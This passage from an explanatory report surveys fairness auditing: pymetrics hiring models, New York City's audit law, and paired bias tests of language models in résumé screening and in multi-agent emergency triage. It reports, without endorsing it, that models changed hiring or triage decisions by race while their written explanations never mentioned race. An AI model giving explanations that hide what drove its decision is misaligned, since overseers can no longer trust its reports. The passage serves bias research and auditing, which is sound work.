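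It is harder to show that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection was no more common there than expected by chance. But those researchers made the applications equally appealing, and real applicants differ. If some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, even unrelated employers will all reject the same people more often than expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they couldn't separate this effect from the vendor's.

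### What the records leave out

The race of about 60% of applicants is unknown. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted adverse impact because they had to exclude positions where too few applicants reported their race. For any one position, though, the true ratio could be higher or lower than the measured one if applicants who disclose their race perform differently from those who don't.

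The records also contain no measure of job performance, so nobody can tell from them how accurately the models picked good workers, whether fairer models would have been less accurate, or whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory alternative. They don't show whom employers later interviewed or hired, either.

The data end in 2022, and another company acquired pymetrics that August. The current pymetrics tests may work differently, and results from game-based tests may not apply to résumé screening, including screening by chatbots.

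### Hiring data that only looked fair

Comparing error rates, unlike comparing selection rates, requires knowing who deserved the job, and often the only label available is what past employers decided. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such labels can be, using an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 40,000 invented résumés to US employers. Applicants aged about 50 got 18% fewer callbacks than equally qualified applicants aged about 30, and those aged about 65 got 35% fewer.

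Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks. They first tried a common fairness correction, deleting older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then compared false positive rates, where a false positive is someone the model predicts will get a callback but whose label is "no callback". When the labels were the employers' own decisions, one of the corrected models seemed to favor older people by about 3 percentage points.

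But those decisions were biased by age. The researchers estimated how much being young had helped each applicant, then switched the labels most likely to have been due to age until younger and older applicants had equal callback rates. Measured against the corrected labels, the same model favored younger people by about 4 points, and a neural network favored them by almost 10.

The researchers explain the reversal with invented numbers. In their example, 100 younger and 100 older applicants got no callback, and a model would call back 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, a gap of 10 points in false positive rates. But 20 of those older applicants missed out only because of their age, and another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of theirs. The model would call back 15 of each 20. Correcting the labels makes the false positive rate 45 out of 120 for younger applicants and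 5 out of 80 for older ones, a gap of about 31 points.

The repaired labels are estimates, since nobody knows which individuals lost a callback because of their age. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with AUCs below 0.6. When the researchers repaired the training labels as well, the first model's gap fell to under 2 points and its AUC fell by about 0.01. That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they used it to repair the test labels too.

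Pymetrics' models could have a similar problem. Their positive examples were people employers had already hired, so an error rate calculated from those examples could hide any bias in the original hiring.

### What New York's audits must compute

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the audit must include selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For tools that only give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of selection rates.

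The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The law also doesn't require auditors to check for age bias, so an audit could miss the problem that Sariola and colleagues found.

Auditors may pool data from several employers, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs, so the imaginary warehouse and finance tool could get a perfect impact ratio. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators and auditors to calculate the ratio separately for each position.

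Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The calculation also excludes applicants who don't disclose their race, because auditors can't estimate it from names and addresses the way Upstart's monitor did.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits published by November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. But readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seemed to have published results from the same analysis. One audit used randomly generated scores for made-up applicants.

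In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 54 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and 20 more applicants didn't give their race. If all 20 were Black, the ratio would be 0.75 if the tool rejected them all and 1.03 if it selected them all. Using this kind of extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

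### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls went to the wrong place. The city had found one problem in 32 cases, while the comptroller found at least 17. Employers also have much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

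The city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI conducts these bias audits.) The department that enforces the law has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and more money, and WilmerHale expects it to become more aggressive in general (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but employers could still publish pooled results that don't show when a test fails for a particular job.

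## Language models in triage and résumé screening

Pymetrics built its models to screen job applicants, so auditors could at least count how many people from each group a model recommended. Most group fairness metrics are hard to apply to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because people use the same model to edit emails, answer medical questions and screen résumés, and it usually replies in ordinary text instead of giving a score.

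### Why the usual metrics fit badly

To calculate error rates, an auditor needs a known population, a prediction about each person, a threshold and a label that records what happened. For a general-purpose model, none of these is fixed. If it writes two patients different 300-word answers, it isn't clear what would count as a false positive.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum et al., 2024) argues that nobody can make a language model fair across all its uses. One reason is that a correction for one use can damage another. A loan decision should ignore an applicant's sex, but a medical answer may depend on it. Developers also can't hide group membership from a model that learns from ordinary writing. For example, a story might explain that Alice found South America easy to travel in because she is from Portugal, and the sentence would no longer make sense without the country. A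 system built from two models can also be unfair even if each model is fair by itself.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop their argument mathematically, so despite the title, it is not a theorem like the ones from the COMPAS dispute. The argument also concerns only a guarantee that covers every use, and they accept that people can still test a specific use. A hospital that uses a model only for triage, for example, has a specific task and population, and it can record outcomes.

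*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes a similar view. When a model's use is unknown, it recommends disclosing how the system is built and how it behaves with different inputs, instead of setting a numerical target such as the four-fifths rule. People who know the setting can then judge the system.

### The paired test

The most common way to test a language model for bias is to give it the same text twice, changing only a name or a word such as "Black", and compare the answers. Economists had already tested employers this way. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which résumés with distinctively white names got substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical résumés with distinctively Black names. It also notes that standard fairness software doesn't support such tests, because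 it requires a labeled task and a real population.

A paired test needs no label. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 on 24,024 pairs of candidates, one with a white name and one with a Black name, asking whether to call back each candidate. In most pairs both candidates got the same answer, which is not evidence of bias either way. Only the white-named candidate got a callback in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs means the callback rate was 2.12 percentage points higher for white names.

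Free-text answers are harder to compare, so *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) uses a second language model to judge whether an answer shows bias that is irrelevant to the question. Names are imprecise signals of race, and any one name may suggest other things, such as age or class. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) therefore uses 40 first names for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

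A paired test shows whether a word changes the model's answer, but not which answer is right. It can also miss serious unfairness. The hospital score that predicted costs would have passed a paired test for race, because race wasn't among its inputs.

### Triage by teams of models

Developers increasingly combine several copies of a model, called agents, into a team that discusses a case before deciding. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion removes racial bias from emergency triage. They used 120 real emergency cases and added only one word, turning "a 47-year-old male" into "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male".

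Each team had five agents, all copies of the same model. The agents first chose a triage level independently, from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing other agents' answers, and a final step combined the five answers into one. The researchers tried four arrangements: each agent saw the answers of all the others, each saw those of its two neighbors in a ring, each saw only the answer of the agent before it in a chain, or one central agent exchanged answers with the other four.

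The 60 runs covered five models in four arrangements, with three runs of each combination. In 57 runs, the Black version got a more urgent triage level on average than the white version, and the other three runs had no gap. The next table combines the four arrangements and gives the average gaps in triage levels, based on about 1,440 pairs of decisions per model.

| Model | Pairs with Black version more urgent | Pairs with white version more urgent | Gap in first answers | Gap in team decisions | Team gap when told to correct for bias |
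|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 97 | 25 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 107 | 47 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 92 | 24 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 72 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 70 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

The gap is very consistent in direction but small. It averages 0.044 of a level across all the models, equivalent to moving about one patient in 23 up by one level. The 60 runs are also weaker evidence than 60 separate experiments because they all used the same 120 cases.

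On average, discussion didn't change the gap, which was 0.044 both in the agents' first answers and in the team's answers. Wang, Wang and Yang report that every model had at least one arrangement in which the team's gap was at least as large as the gap in first answers. Much of this could be chance. Mistral's gap in first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four arrangements, although the agents hadn't yet seen each other's answers, so the arrangement couldn't have affected them.

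The obvious ways to correct the gap did not work. Telling the final step to ignore race, or removing the word that stated race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 in either direction, because the agents' triage levels already reflected race. Telling every agent to recognize and set aside its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and arrangement.

The researchers had more success when they gave each of the five agents a different version of the patient (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated). When every agent saw all the others' answers, the gap between the agents with the Black and white versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the ordinary team's gap. But such a team makes one decision for all the versions, so its decision can't differ by race.

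Removing the race word before any agent sees the case also closed the gap completely and left accuracy about the same. This is a simpler solution when that word is the only sign of race, but other details in a real record may reveal it.

### Whether the triage gap is unfair

Comparing error rates would have revealed almost no problem. For 60 of the cases, the researchers compared the teams' decisions with the triage levels in the hospital's records, and each model's average error for the Black and white versions differed by no more than 0.034 of a level.

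Wang, Wang and Yang consider the gap unfair whichever group it favors, because care should depend on what patients need, not on who they are. Emergency departments also have limited staff and beds, so treating one patient sooner can delay another's care. Patients whose cases are rated too urgent may get unnecessary tests or hospital stays.

Patients with identical records can have different needs. At the hospital that used the cost-based score, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. If emergency records similarly understate Black patients' illness, a slightly more urgent level might be more accurate for them.

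However, the study gives no evidence that the models were making such a correction. They also tended to rate the Hispanic and Asian versions as more urgent than the white one. When the researchers had two of the models explain their decisions, 62 of 720 pairs got different triage levels, and none of the 1,983 explanations for those pairs mentioned race. A hospital that wanted to correct for incomplete records could do so openly and check whether the size of the correction matched patients' needs.

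### What a check on a single model can miss

Wang, Wang and Yang argue that testing each model separately can't show that a team of models is safe. Their results on race don't support this very strongly, because a paired test of any of the five models alone would have found the gap. Checks that use only one version of each patient would have missed it, because each decision seems reasonable on its own.

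Their results on sex are closer to what they claim. Qwen3 showed no sex bias when tested alone. But in teams with a central agent, the gap between men and women in recommended scans changed in ten cases after the first round of discussion, each time in men's favor. By the final decision there was no gap. This suggests that discussion can create a temporary bias that the model alone doesn't have, but the evidence is only ten cases from one model.

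Their practical advice doesn't depend on that result. They recommend running the complete system once for each version of a patient and comparing the final decisions. This fits Anthis and colleagues' point that a system built from fair parts isn't necessarily fair.

### Hiring tests with realistic details

A model can also pass a paired test because the test is too simple. Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias in hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this for prompts that contained little besides a résumé. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

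With these details, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, even though the prompts still contained instructions against bias. Mistral's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no for a job at Meta. Every gap favored Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Removing the mentions of diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

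The gaps were also hard to predict. When the three models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the racial gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Deleting names wouldn't fully solve the problem. Models also favored candidates in alumni groups from Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over candidates from Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in other ways too, so race may not explain all of that gap.

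### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models themselves. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to race or gender. The researchers' method has three steps:

1. Give the model many short texts about people of different races and average its internal numbers separately for the Black and white versions.
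2. Use the difference between the two averages to find the direction in which the model represents race.
3. When the model reads a real résumé, move its numbers to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

For example, if the white average is 4 and the Black average is 6 on this scale, every candidate gets a 5. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model. This method is similar to erasing age or race from an X-ray model's features.

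The edit typically reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always kept them below 2.5 points. It also reduced the gaps between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction for race using unrelated texts. They measured any loss of ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
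| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Editing lowered general-knowledge scores negligibly for two models and noticeably for one. The study has no data on job performance, so it can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse candidates.

The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so an employer can use it on a model that it runs itself but not on one that it reaches through an online service, which only the developer can edit. The prompts were more realistic than earlier ones, but most lacked a detailed job description.

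### Newer résumé studies

Such evidence may soon matter in court. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only model that favored white names. Its gap of 2.12 points was slightly larger than the 1.6 points found among human employers in an earlier experiment with about 83,000 invented applications. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favored Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one older model.

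Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations and included disability, which most such studies leave out. They stated each candidate's group instead of hinting at it with a name. The models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In past experiments, human employers responded positively to Black candidates 32% less often and to disabled candidates 41% less often.

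The researchers also compared ten of these models with earlier versions trained only to predict text. The later training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. This may be partly because the earlier versions barely responded to anything about a candidate, and the later training also made the models three to five times as responsive to qualifications.

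The disability penalty may come from gaps in the training data. Olmo-3 is the only model family in the study with fully public training data. In its safety data, texts supporting equality for disabled people were 34% less common than texts supporting gender equality and 40% less common than texts supporting racial equality. This fits the results but doesn't prove that the gaps caused the penalty.

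Studies don't all agree on which gender the models favor. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work, most of which found that models favor women. It suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered wording in job advertisements. An employer therefore can't assume that a published result applies to its own prompt. If many employers use the same few models, one preference could affect applicants across the labor market, much like systemic rejection at pymetrics.

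### When equal treatment gives the wrong answer

All these tests treat any difference between groups as a fault, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. The US military draft, for instance, applies only to men. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) defines difference awareness as the ability to recognize when groups should be treated differently.

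"Fairness through Difference Awareness" presents eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, the right answer treats two groups differently for half the questions and alike for the other half. Four sets ask about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or whether a synagogue may consider only Reform Jews for a leadership job. The other four depend on values, such as whether a costume is more offensive on one person than on another.

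The researchers use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half for which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness takes those correct answers and divides them by themselves plus the times the model wrongly picked a group in the second half. With invented numbers, an instruction to ignore group differences might have this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
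| Groups differ: right group chosen | 600 | 400 |
| Groups differ: wrong group chosen | 100 | 50 |
| Groups differ: "no difference" chosen | 300 | 550 |
| Groups alike: a group wrongly chosen | 200 | 80 |
| Groups alike: "no difference" chosen | 800 | 920 |
| Difference awareness | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Contextual awareness | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All questions answered correctly | 70% | 66% |

The instruction makes the model better at avoiding false distinctions but less accurate overall. Here, fairness in the sense of treating every group alike conflicts with accuracy.

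Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructing three of the larger models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every set of questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might say that neither sex was.

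Accuracy fell much more on questions about values, where the "correct" answer is partly the researchers' own judgment. One set asks whether there should be more effort to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and people who oppose affirmative action would dispute the answers. The factual questions therefore provide the clearest evidence of a loss of accuracy, although the loss was smaller.

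The conflict may also be partly avoidable. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is easier. Results improved on four benchmarks across ten models when the models were prompted to identify any relevant difference before deciding. By contrast, when Wang, Phan and colleagues simply encouraged models to distinguish between groups, the models also did so more often when they shouldn't have.

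### What developers report

Leading AI developers publish a system card describing the safety tests for each major model. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.6 lists one bias evaluation, "First-Person Fairness", which OpenAI also listed for GPT-5.5. It tests whether a chatbot treats its users differently because of traits such as gender or race. A chatbot could pass by treating recruiters equally well, whatever their names, and still favor some of the applicants whose résumés those recruiters upload because of the applicants' gender or race.

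Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists three tests under bias and integrity. One concerns elections. Another measures political even-handedness, which Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The third is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b already had nearly perfect scores on BBQ in 2024, so it may no longer be very informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5's results on bias and integrity were similar to those of the company's previous models.

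These lists don't include a paired test of hiring or triage decisions, or of a team of models. Good average performance can't replace such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 64.7 out of 100 on a test of medical work for clinicians, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't break it down by patients' race or sex. Even with such a breakdown, equal scores could hide unequal treatment, as they did in the triage study.

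Developers can't test every use in advance, but they know far more than outsiders about how people use their models. Anthis and colleagues want developers to share information about real use and about how their models respond, so that other researchers can test the uses that matter most. Until developers do, a hospital or employer that wants to know how a model treats its patients or applicants will have to run paired tests itself, using its own prompts and the complete system.
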